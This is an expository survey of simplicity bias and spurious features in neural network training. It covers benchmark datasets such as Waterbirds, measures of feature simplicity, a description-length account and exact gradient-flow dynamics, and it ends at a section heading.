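# Simplicity bias and the early detection of spurious features in neural network training

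## Spurious features, groups and worst-group accuracy

A neural network trained on labelled examples often comes to depend on a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a classifier might sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water, and nearly all the landbirds against forest, the background alone is enough to label most of the photographs correctly. A classifier that depends on this spurious feature will mislabel a duck in a forest. The *core feature* is the bird itself, with its shape and plumage, which predicts the label in training and wherever people will use the model.

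Ordinary datasets contain many such features, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) list several in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of butterflies also show flowers, and most pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding the fish. Networks for recognising pneumonia turned out to depend on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays. Text datasets contain spurious features too. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that in a widely used set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" and "nobody" are correlated with the label "contradiction" because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences.

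Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the bird problem, making the background the prediction target, and the bird became the spurious feature.

Researchers usually attribute networks' dependence on spurious features to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to favour simple functions or features over complex ones that predict as well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a classifier for white swans and bears. A simple rule based on colour alone fails only on polar bears, while a more complex rule that infers shape could be almost perfect. There are several competing accounts of what makes one feature simpler than another.

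### Groups and two kinds of accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues turned the bird example into a dataset, Waterbirds, which became a standard benchmark. They took an existing collection of bird photographs, cut each bird out of its surroundings, and pasted it onto a picture of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind received the matching background and 5% the other one. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give the resulting counts:

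| Group | Training images | Share | Kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | majority |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | majority |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | minority |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | minority |

A *group* is the set of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. The spurious feature agrees with the label in a *majority group* and disagrees with it in a *minority group*. These terms refer to agreement, not only to size, so waterbirds on water form a majority group even though landbirds on land outnumber them by more than three to one.

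*Correlation strength* is the share of training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. For Waterbirds it is 4,555 out of 4,795, or 95%. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) write it as λ in *Complexity Matters*. In their two-class setting, where both values of each feature are equally common, λ = 0.5 means the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and λ = 1 means the training data contain no minority examples.

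*Average accuracy* is the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy the model gets on any single group. Some papers report worst-group error instead, which is one minus worst-group accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds test set so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, because the small groups would otherwise have too few test images for a stable estimate. They then computed average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* set. This average estimates how well the model would do on new images with the same mix of groups as the training set. They also balanced the validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings, but warned that in a typical application it would be as skewed as the training data.

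A classifier that used only the background would be right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example. On Waterbirds, its average accuracy would be 95% and its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

### Ordinary training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It uses these weights to compute an output from the pixels of an image. In a task with two classes, the output can be a single score, the *logit*. A positive logit means the network predicts one class, a negative logit means it predicts the other, and a logit far from zero means the prediction is confident. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts the logit into the probability of the positive class, so a logit of 3 corresponds to about 95%. With more classes, the network computes one logit for each and predicts the class with the largest logit.

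The *loss* measures how bad the output is for a given example. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. With a logit of 3, the loss is about 0.05 if the positive class is correct and about 3.05 if it is not. Theoretical work often uses the squared difference between the output and a label coded as +1 or −1, which is easier to analyse. Yang and colleagues use it in their proofs.

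Training changes the weights in small steps. In each step of gradient descent the computer works out the *gradient*, which records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is slow, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, a procedure known as stochastic gradient descent. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*. Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds in batches of 128 images, which makes about 38 steps per epoch, for 300 epochs.

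The standard aim of all these steps is to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible, with every example counting equally. The technical name is *empirical risk minimisation*, which papers shorten to ERM; "ordinary training" means the same thing here. It makes no use of groups. Still, one can write the average loss as a sum over groups, each with its share as its weight:

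average loss = 0.730 × (loss on landbirds on land) + 0.220 × (loss on waterbirds on water) + 0.038 × (loss on landbirds on water) + 0.012 × (loss on waterbirds on land)

A typical batch of 128 holds about 93 landbirds on land, 28 waterbirds on water, five landbirds on water and one or two waterbirds on land. The majority groups carry 95% of the weight in the average loss, so a change that lowers their loss also lowers the average unless it raises the loss on the minority groups by more than nineteen times as much. Ordinary training can therefore greatly increase the loss on the minority groups for a small improvement on the rest. Some methods counter this by giving minority examples more weight, though the results depend on model size.

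### Three other datasets

**CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities' faces, with 162,770 in its training set. The label is hair colour, blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is gender, recorded as a yes-or-no attribute. The majority groups are blond women and non-blond men. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images, or 0.9% of the training set. The correlation already existed in the photographs and was not created by combining images. The drawback is that researchers cannot produce more images of blond men for the test set, whereas they can make more images of waterbirds on land.

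**Colored MNIST** adds colour as the spurious feature to MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Two different versions share this name. The version in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and two colours, red and green. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how to build it. First, the labels of a quarter of the images are flipped at random, so a model that read every digit correctly would still reach only 75% accuracy. Each image then gets a colour, which disagrees with the final label in 10% of one half of the training images and 20% of the other half. Colour therefore agrees with the label in 85% of the training set and predicts it better than the digit does. In the test set, colour disagrees with the label in 90% of images, so a model that follows colour would fall from 85% accuracy in training to 10% in the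 test, while one that reads the digit would stay at 75%.

Yang and colleagues use a version with five classes, each made of two consecutive digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). Each class has its own colour, which is used for 99.5% of its training images. Each remaining image is given one of the other four colours at random. This gives 25 groups, including 20 minority groups that together contain about 250 of the 50,000 training images, or roughly a dozen each. The labels here are clean, so the digit predicts the class better than the colour does, but only by half a percentage point.

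**MNIST-CIFAR** images place an MNIST digit above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Shah and colleagues introduced the dataset with 50,000 training images, pairing the digit 0 with automobiles in one class and the digit 1 with trucks in the other. Either half predicts the label perfectly (a correlation strength of 100%), so there are no minority examples and nothing in the training data marks one half as core and the other as spurious. Later work treats the digit, the simpler half, as the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues added versions in which the digit matches the label in only 99% or 95% of training images. The minority groups together make up the remaining 1% or 5%, and the test set contains all four groups in equal numbers.

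### The gap

In their comparison of methods, Yang and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy, only 2.3 percentage points above what the background alone would give, and 62.6% worst-group accuracy. A pure background classifier would get 0% on the worst group, so the network made some use of the bird, but 62.6% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Waterbirds on land are such a small group that, at 62.6% accuracy, errors on them would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

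A network can fit the rare training images in a way that does not carry over to new ones. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that also averaged 97.3% on new images, with 60.0% in the worst group, even though it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On CelebA the gap was wider, at 94.8% against 41.1%, despite near-perfect accuracy on the training images of every group.

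Most of the loss in worst-group accuracy comes from the correlation between birds and backgrounds, rather than from waterbirds on land being hard to recognise. Kirichenko and colleagues generated new versions of Waterbirds at several correlation strengths and trained the same kind of network on each. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the backgrounds were balanced, 73.8% at a correlation strength of 95%, and 38.4% at 100%. Their 73.8% is more than ten points above the figure from Yang and colleagues at the same nominal strength, so the exact size of the gap also depends on the images and the training settings.

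Newer work confirms that the gap can mostly close when the groups are known. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for group DRO, a method that trains on the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training image. But when *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the Waterbirds minority group, worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the methods it compared.

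Group labels take a lot of work to collect, and someone has to suspect the background before anyone can label it. An alternative would be to use the order in which a network learns its features. Whether that can work depends on three questions. The first is why gradient descent learns simple features such as the background first. The second is whether the network learns the core feature, the bird, later, learns it poorly, or learns it but makes too little use of it. The third is whether the early phase of training reveals the spurious feature. If the output depends almost entirely on the background after two epochs, which is fewer than eighty steps on Waterbirds, then the outputs at that point might be enough to identify the images that break the correlation, before anyone has named the feature or labelled any groups.

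## What makes a feature simple

The usual explanation for the gap on Waterbirds is that the background is simpler than the bird. Few people would dispute this for blue water, but a bamboo forest has a lot of fine detail, and whether it counts as simple depends on the measure. Researchers use at least six measures, which agree on many textbook examples but disagree on some cases that matter for spurious features.

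### Six measures

Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that reaches the best accuracy the feature allows. If the feature is a single number between −1 and 1, with all positive examples above 0.1 and all negative ones below −0.1, one threshold at 0 separates the classes. In what they call a 5-slab feature, the two classes alternate across five intervals, so a classifier needs four thresholds. This measure does not depend on how often the feature predicts the label correctly. They also built a noisy linear feature on which a linear classifier can reach at most 95% accuracy, and it still counts as simpler than a 5-slab feature that predicts every label correctly.

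Other papers measure a feature's simplicity by its noise. Suppose a feature averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. Its noise-to-signal ratio is 1/2, and a lower ratio means a simpler feature. Qiu and colleagues point out that several papers reduce the core and spurious features to one bit each and set their simplicity by the noise added to each bit. Magnitude is a related but separate measure. Multiplying the feature by ten raises its magnitude from 2 to 20 but leaves the ratio at 1/2, because the noise also grows tenfold.

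Qiu and colleagues work with Boolean functions, which take inputs coded as +1 or −1 and return +1 or −1. Any such function can be written as a sum of products of its inputs, and its *degree* is the largest number of inputs multiplied together. For example, x₁ has degree 1, and x₁x₂, which is positive when the two inputs agree, has degree 2. A *parity* function multiplies d inputs together. A *staircase* function adds up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to the product of d inputs, and Qiu and colleagues take the sign of the sum. Two features of equal degree can differ greatly in difficulty. The time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with d, because no group of fewer than d inputs carries any information about the label. For a staircase it grows only polynomially, because x₁ alone carries some information and each later term builds on the one before.

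The order of the statistical moment accounts for this difference. The first moment of the inputs is their average, the second covers variances and products of pairs, the third covers products of three, and so on. A feature's order is the lowest moment in which the classes differ. If the photographs in one class are darker on average, brightness is a first-order feature. If the label is x₁x₂, each input averages zero in both classes and only the product differs, so the order is two. A parity of d inputs has order d. A staircase of any length has order one, so this measure ranks staircases of degree 7 and degree 14 equally, although the longer one takes longer to learn.

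Frequency describes how quickly a function changes with its input. Over the same interval, a single threshold changes sign once and a 5-slab feature changes sign four times, so the slab feature has the higher frequency. Rahaman and colleagues popularized this measure in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019). For images, frequency also refers to how finely a pattern varies from pixel to pixel. A smooth change from sky to sea is low-frequency, and the barbs of a feather are high-frequency.

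The last measure is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of a function. The ideal version, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function. Nobody can calculate it in general, so researchers approximate it by compression. For example, a Boolean function of seven inputs is a table of 2⁷ = 128 outputs. If all the outputs are +1, the table compresses to almost nothing, while a random table hardly compresses at all.

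### Where the measures disagree

A short description does not guarantee that a network will learn a function easily. The parity of seven inputs can be described as "multiply all the inputs", but it has the highest possible degree and is among the hardest functions of seven inputs for gradient descent to learn.

Measures of simplicity can disagree in another way about a spurious pixel. Suppose one corner pixel has brightness *b* in every image of one class and is black in the other class. Whether the pixel is bright or barely visible, it needs one linear piece, has degree one and order one, has a short description, and has the same frequency in the image. Changing *b* changes only the pixel's magnitude and, if the camera adds a fixed amount of noise, its noise-to-signal ratio. But brightness also affects how fast gradient descent learns the pixel. In a linear model, a pixel with weight *w*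 adds *w* × *b* to the score. The gradient for *w* is proportional to *b*, so each step changes *w* in proportion to *b* and the score in proportion to *b*². At the start of training, a pixel with a tenth of the brightness therefore changes the score one hundredth as fast.

A faint feature with a linear boundary is simpler than a vivid one with a nonlinear boundary if simplicity means fewer linear pieces, but the vivid one is simpler if it means greater magnitude. Finding out which property matters requires varying each while holding constant the other and how well the features predict the label.

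### Predictiveness and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, the probability that it indicates the correct label, from its *availability*, which covers everything that makes a network use the feature more than its predictivity justifies. For a spurious feature, predictivity is the same as correlation strength.

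Their artificial datasets contain two hidden numbers per example, one core and one spurious. Each number averages +μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers multiply each number by an amplification factor and by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then add the two resulting vectors to form the input. They can also first pass a number through several random nonlinear layers, which a network must undo to recover it. They call this nesting. Amplification is the same as magnitude, and nesting is similar to the number of linear pieces. Predictivity depends only on μ, and here the noise-to-signal ratio is 1/μ. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a ratio of 0.78, and 85% to a ratio of 0.96. In this set-up, the noise-to-signal ratio therefore measures how well a feature predicts the class, rather than how easily a network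 can extract it.

The networks had eight layers and trained on 3,200 examples. Hermann and colleagues then tested each network on 900 points covering all combinations of the two numbers, and measured how much its decisions followed the spurious number rather than the core one. They subtracted the same score for the statistically optimal classifier, because some use of a correlated feature is reasonable. When both features were 90% predictive and neither was nested, the networks relied more on the amplified one, although both had a linear boundary. With enough amplification, they relied on the spurious feature even when it was less predictive, for example when it was 85% predictive and 64 times stronger than a core feature that was 90% predictive. In a separate experiment with equal amplification, networks relied more on a shallowly nested feature than on a deeply nested one.

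Magnitude and nonlinearity both affect which feature a network uses. But since Hermann and colleagues varied them one at a time, their results do not show how small a linear feature's magnitude must be before the network uses a higher-magnitude nonlinear feature instead.

They also derived a rule for how predictivity and amplification trade off in a very wide two-layer network, which is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. By this rule, an 85% feature overtakes a 90% feature once it is amplified about 1.24 times as much. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the proof assumes that each feature varies little within a class. The rule applies to networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and so make the network nonlinear. For linear networks, the same analysis gives no bias towards the amplified feature.

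Linear networks can still be affected by spurious features. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on clustered data in which most examples belonged to clusters with the spurious feature. The larger clusters had more influence on the trained network, and the effect vanished only when the examples within each cluster were nearly identical. They therefore consider it risky to assume, as Hermann and colleagues do, that this variation is small. The two results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues studied the effect of making a feature stronger, while Lim, Kim and Moon studied the effect of making it more common.

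Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 on images containing a circle and a square, with the colour of one shape as the core feature and the colour of the other as the spurious feature. When the spurious shape was four times as large as the core one, the network relied on it too heavily even though it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, with the bird's predictivity fixed at 99%, networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, or when they cut patches out of the background, removed its colour or added noise to it.

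Blurring the background had the same effect, which counts against the view that low-frequency patterns are the simple ones. Blurring removes only fine detail, so it should have made little difference if the networks had used only the broad, low-frequency layout of the background.

### Three claims under one name

Papers use "simplicity bias" for three different claims. The first is that untrained networks with random weights tend to produce simple functions. The second is that gradient descent learns simple features before complex ones. The third is that the finished model uses only the simple features.

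Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew the weights of a small untrained network at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw produced. The network had seven Boolean inputs and one output, so there were 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. But some functions appeared many times, and all the frequent ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a compression-based estimate of description length. Using a different measure of complexity, they found the same pattern in how a larger image network labelled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

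This bias depends on how the weights are drawn. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) varied the spread of the random weights in ten-layer networks. When the spread is large enough, the network enters a regime called chaotic. Any particular simple function is still more likely than any particular complex one, but there are so many more complex functions that a typical draw is complex. For example, if each complex function is a thousand times less likely than each simple one, but there are a million times as many complex functions, a random draw is a thousand times more likely to be complex than simple.

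None of this implies that networks learn simple features first. A training method could draw random weights repeatedly until one draw fit every training label. Its results would mostly be simple, because random networks are biased toward simplicity, but it would have no early phase in which it had learned one feature and not the other. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect their result to training by informally assuming that stochastic gradient descent picks almost evenly among all the weight settings that fit the training data. This assumption is about where training ends, so it leaves open how training gets there.

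A network that learns the simple feature first may still use both features at the end, because it can add the complex feature later. Shah and colleagues report that trained networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature in their datasets. But in the datasets of Qiu and colleagues, a network given an unlimited supply of fresh examples eventually fitted the core function perfectly, even when the correlation strength was 99%. Lim and colleagues also distinguish learning speed from final use in their theory of linear networks. These networks learn a feature faster when its average size is larger, but beyond a certain size the trained network gives the feature a smaller weight, because a large input needs only a small weight to move the output.

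Early detection of spurious features depends on the claim that networks learn simpler features first. It would still work if the finished model also used the core feature. It might fail if the network learned the spurious and core features at the same pace, even if it computed only simple functions when its weights were random.

### Is "simple" only another word for "learned early"?

Qiu and colleagues define a feature's complexity by when and in what pattern gradient-based training learns it. This risks making it true by definition that networks learn simple features first. *Prediction depth*, which is measured from the layers of a trained network, is open to a similar objection.

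We can answer part of the objection by timing how long a network takes to learn each feature alone, then testing what happens when both are present, because the definition does not determine the result of that test. For example, Qiu and colleagues found that a spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature even when the two are almost equally complex. They also chose the degree of each function before training, and the difficulty of parities was already known.

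A more complete answer is to define simplicity without training a network on the task. Definitions based on linear pieces, degree, moment order, description length, amplification and nesting all do this. Hermann and colleagues also describe earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen (2020) in which two image features were equally predictive. Trained networks usually came to represent the feature that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network.

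Lim and colleagues offer a measure for real images, which have no known degree or amplification factor. It starts from the network's *neural tangent kernel*, a table K with one entry for every pair of training examples. Each entry records how much a small training step on one example would change the output on the other. If g lists the labels that a feature would assign, coded +1 and −1, then

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

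where ‖g‖² is the number of examples and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. Take four photographs, two on water and two on land, with a waterbird and a landbird on each background. Suppose a step on one photograph changes the output by 1 on every photograph with the same background, itself included, and by 0 on the others. Background labels then score 8 / (4 × √8), or about 0.71. Bird labels score 0, because steps on the waterbird and on the landbird cancel out whenever the background is the same.

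This score can be computed from the starting weights, before training. It is closely tied to learning speed because, in a very wide network, the kernel determines how fast gradient descent fits each set of labels. But its predictions can be wrong for ordinary networks, because their kernels change during training.

In the cleanest test, Lim and colleagues added a spurious patch to the corner of MNIST digits and found that its availability rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to 7 × 7 pixels. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. This is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting a trained network's predictions on the test images. They also report that the availability score can miss a spurious feature when a stronger one dominates the labels.

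### Simplicity as the length of a code

If description length is the right measure, it should predict which feature a network will end up using. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out such a prediction and tested it. They picture training as a problem of sending messages. A receiver already has the training images and needs the labels. The sender first transmits a model that predicts labels from images, then whatever extra information the receiver needs to get every label right. The total length of this two-part code, in bits, is

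total length = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

L(p) is the description length of the model p. Each term in the sum is the cross-entropy loss on one training example, in bits, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label y of image x. If that probability is 50%, the term is one bit.

The cost of the model is paid once, while the cost of the labels grows with the number of examples N. If h(p) is the average number of bits per label, the expected total is L(p) + N × h(p). The theory predicts that a trained network will behave like the model with the smallest total. With few examples, a cheap model wins even if it predicts poorly. With many examples, a better predictor repays its higher initial cost. A spurious model and a core model have equal totals when

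N = [L(core) − L(spurious)] / [h(spurious) − h(core)]

For example, suppose the digit in a coloured-digit dataset always predicts the label but takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour does. If the colour agrees with the label in 75% of examples, encoding the labels using the colour takes 0.81 bits per label, and the switch to the digit comes at about 2,500 examples. At 95% agreement, it takes only 0.29 bits per label, so the switch comes at about 7,000 examples. At 100%, the labels need no extra bits, so the switch never comes, however large the dataset. In MNIST-CIFAR, too, the simpler feature always predicts the label.

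More data can also lead a network away from the core feature. Training data often mixes several environments, such as photographs from different hospitals, and the link between the spurious feature and the label may differ between them. A model that identified the environment and used the appropriate link could predict better than the core feature alone, but it would fail in a new environment. It would also need a long description, so the theory predicts that networks learn it only when N is very large. Networks should therefore rely on the core feature only when N lies between a lower limit, N_min, above which the core feature gives a shorter total description than the simple spurious feature, and an upper limit, N_max, above which the environment-specific model gives the shortest. Collecting more data improves the network's reliability below N_min but reduces it above N_max.

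To test this, Marty and colleagues modified the two-class version of Colored MNIST. Each image belongs to one of two environments, which have opposite links between colour and label. The last column of pixels can also hold a "watermark", a pattern of 32 black or white pixels drawn from that environment's bank. A network that had learned all the patterns could identify the environment and then predict the label from the colour.

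The researchers tested the two ends of the window on separate versions of the data. The version for the lower end had no watermark, the digit always gave the correct label, and colour agreed with the label in 75% of images. In the version for the upper end, the environments were equally common, so colour alone carried no information. They also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the digit to 85% accuracy, and used 50 watermark patterns per environment.

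The theory requires a value for L(p), which Marty and colleagues estimated from how many examples a network needs to learn a feature. They shuffled every other feature, trained networks on larger and larger samples, and recorded the loss on new examples at each size. The loss falls as the sample grows and eventually levels off. L(p) is the excess over that final level, summed across all the examples. A feature that a network can learn from a few examples therefore has a short description.

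They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of many sizes with all the features present. After each run, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. The observed switching point was the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in absolute terms. As the theory predicts, networks stopped relying on colour at smaller dataset sizes when it was less predictive, and they relied on the digit up to larger dataset sizes when the bank of watermarks was larger.

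The high correlation is good evidence that description length is related to which feature a network uses. It is weaker evidence against the charge of circularity, because the description lengths come from training the same type of network on each feature separately. The theory adds a prediction of which feature a network will use when more than one is available, and at what dataset size. N counts training examples, not training steps, and every network was trained until its loss stopped improving, so the result does not show that a single network switches from colour to digit during one training run.

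Another limit is that the theory compares only models that each use one type of feature. It therefore predicts an abrupt switch, but the real networks shifted gradually and used both features around the crossing point. The experiments were also limited to small networks with two hidden layers, because estimating description lengths requires training many networks from scratch. Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining shortens the descriptions of complex features, which would make the switch to the core feature happen earlier.

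### Where the bias helps and where it hurts

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias in versions of CLIP, a much larger model from OpenAI that is trained to match images with text. In versions built on ResNets, they replaced the ReLU units with smoother functions, which should strengthen the bias. In a version built on a vision transformer, they rescaled the normalisation layers.

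To check that the bias had changed, they blended one image into another in a single frequency band at a time and recorded how much the model's logits moved. Their measure is the sensitivity to low frequencies divided by the sensitivity to high frequencies. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. An older measure based on overall sensitivity stayed almost constant.

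A stronger bias raised average accuracy over the CIFAR-10 test set and two newer, mildly shifted versions of it from 90.7% to 92.1%. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, less smoothing worked best. The ResNet-50's average score rose from 34.9 to 36.6, but its score on shifted data fell from 27.4 to 27.0, so the whole gain came from images like those in training. A larger ResNet-101 improved on the shifted data, from 27.5 to 30.9. The vision transformer started with a stronger bias than either ResNet, and weakening that bias slightly gave its best average on iWildCam. Chang and colleagues speculate that the tiny CIFAR-10 images carry most of their content in low frequencies, while wildlife photographs require finer detail.

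A stronger bias made the models less robust to most adversarial attacks, which use the model's gradients to find small changes that cause errors. Under one standard attack, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 fell from 41.2% to 26.6% at the level of smoothing that gave the best CIFAR-10 average. Weakening the bias in the vision transformer raised its accuracy under that attack from 21.7% to 32.5%. None of these tests separates a core feature from a known spurious one, so they do not show whether a stronger bias would make a classifier rely more on backgrounds. If a spurious feature is a coarse, low-frequency pattern, the smoothing that helped on CIFAR-10 could well make a classifier rely on it more.

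## Why gradient descent learns some features before others

Gradient descent can learn a spurious feature before a core one even in a model with only two inputs and two weights, which has an exact solution.

### A model with two features

Let *y* be the label, coded +1 or −1. Let *a* be the spurious attribute, also +1 or −1, which equals *y* in a share α of the training examples, so α is the correlation strength. Each input is the pair

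x = (b_c·y, b_s·a)

where b_c and b_s are the magnitudes of the core and spurious features. On Waterbirds, *y* would stand for the kind of bird and *a* for the background.

A linear model multiplies the two inputs by weights w_c and w_s and adds the results. Its output is C·y + S·a, where C = b_c·w_c is the contribution of the core feature and S = b_s·w_s is that of the spurious feature. On a majority example *a* equals *y*, so the score in favour of the correct label is C + S. On a minority example *a* equals −*y*, so the score is C − S, and the model misclassifies every such example when S is larger than C.

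Suppose the loss is half the average squared difference between output and label. The mathematics is easiest for *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Time *t* then corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The two contributions change at the rates

dC/dt = b_c² × [(1 − C) − (2α − 1)·S]

dS/dt = b_s² × [(2α − 1)·(1 − C) − S]

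The factor 2α − 1 is the average of y·a, which is +1 on majority examples and −1 on minority examples. The magnitudes are squared, as was the brightness of the corner pixel in the earlier example.

If both weights start at zero, C initially grows at the rate b_c² and S at the rate b_s²(2α − 1). At α = 0.95, the imperfect correlation reduces S's initial growth rate by only 10%, whereas doubling the spurious feature's magnitude quadruples it. At this α, S initially grows faster than C if the spurious feature is more than about 5% larger than the core feature.

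Take α = 0.95, b_c = 1 and b_s = 2, so that S starts growing at 3.6 and C at 1. Solving the equations gives the scores

majority: C + S = 1 − 0.95·e^(−4.84t) − 0.05·e^(−0.157t)

minority: C − S = 1 + 0.59·e^(−4.84t) − 1.59·e^(−0.157t)

The error has two components, or modes. One shrinks at a rate of about 4.84 and the other at about 0.157, roughly thirty times more slowly. Nearly all of the error on the majority examples is in the fast mode, while the error on the minority examples persists until the slow mode shrinks.

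| Time *t* | Core, C | Spurious, S | Majority score | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.87 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.95 | −0.35 |
| 2.95 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

By *t* = 1 the model fits the majority examples almost perfectly but still gets every minority example wrong. It starts classifying the minority examples correctly at about *t* = 2.95, which is 295 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. (Yang and colleagues prove a related separation for a nonlinear network.) The spurious feature also slows learning of the core feature, since C would have reached 0.63 by *t* = 1 if the core feature had been the only input.

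C eventually reaches 1 and S returns to 0, so the finished model uses only the core feature. The same happens at every correlation strength below 100%, but the time C takes to overtake S grows quickly as minority examples become rarer. At α = 0.99, C overtakes S at about *t* = 14.7, five times later. At α = 1, as in MNIST-CIFAR, C never overtakes S. Training stops with S = 0.8 and C = 0.2, in proportion to the squared magnitudes, and the model would fail on any new image in which the features disagree.

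So an early preference for the spurious feature need not last. In this model, though, the core feature has no noise, and the minority examples keep producing a gradient until the model uses that feature to classify them correctly. A network large enough to memorise those examples can fit them without the core feature, which ends the shift away from the spurious feature early.

### Why learning comes in steps

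The order in which the two-feature model learns its features comes from the size of the inputs. If all inputs were uncorrelated and had the same variance, a one-layer linear model would learn every direction at the same relative pace.

Adding a second layer changes this, even with no nonlinear units between the layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved this case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2014), and Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give a compact derivation. They start from the table of correlations between every input and every output. A standard decomposition splits this table into separate links, each of which joins one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. The *singular value* of a link, *s*, measures how strongly its two patterns vary together. If σ is the amount of a link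 that the network has learned so far, then

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The rate contains σ itself because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other layer. When both layers are close to zero, neither can change quickly. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

σ(t) = s / [1 + (s/σ(0) − 1)·e^(−2st)]

The learned strength of a link stays near zero at first, then rises steeply and levels off at the link's singular value, *s*. The rise comes at a time roughly proportional to 1/*s*. For example, if two links have singular values of 3 and 1 and both strengths start at 0.001, the first reaches half its final value at *t* = 1.33 and 95% at *t* = 1.83, by which time the second is at only 4% of its final value. The second reaches half at *t* = 3.45.

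Between the two rises, the loss hardly changes because the network is near a *saddle point*, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. The gradient is tiny near such a point, so training plateaus until the next link has grown large enough to lower the loss noticeably. Researchers call this pattern *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*.

The derivation assumes gradient flow on the squared loss, nearly zero initial weights that already line up with the links, and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The alignment assumption is mild, since small weights tend to line up early in training. The input assumption is a bigger problem here, because spurious features are correlated with core features by definition. Under these assumptions, a classifier with a single output also has only one link, which blends the core and spurious features. The result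 therefore explains why a network with many outputs learns in stages, but for two classes, the order in which the network learns core and spurious features has to come from unequal inputs, as in the two-feature model, or from nonlinear units.

### Networks with nonlinear units

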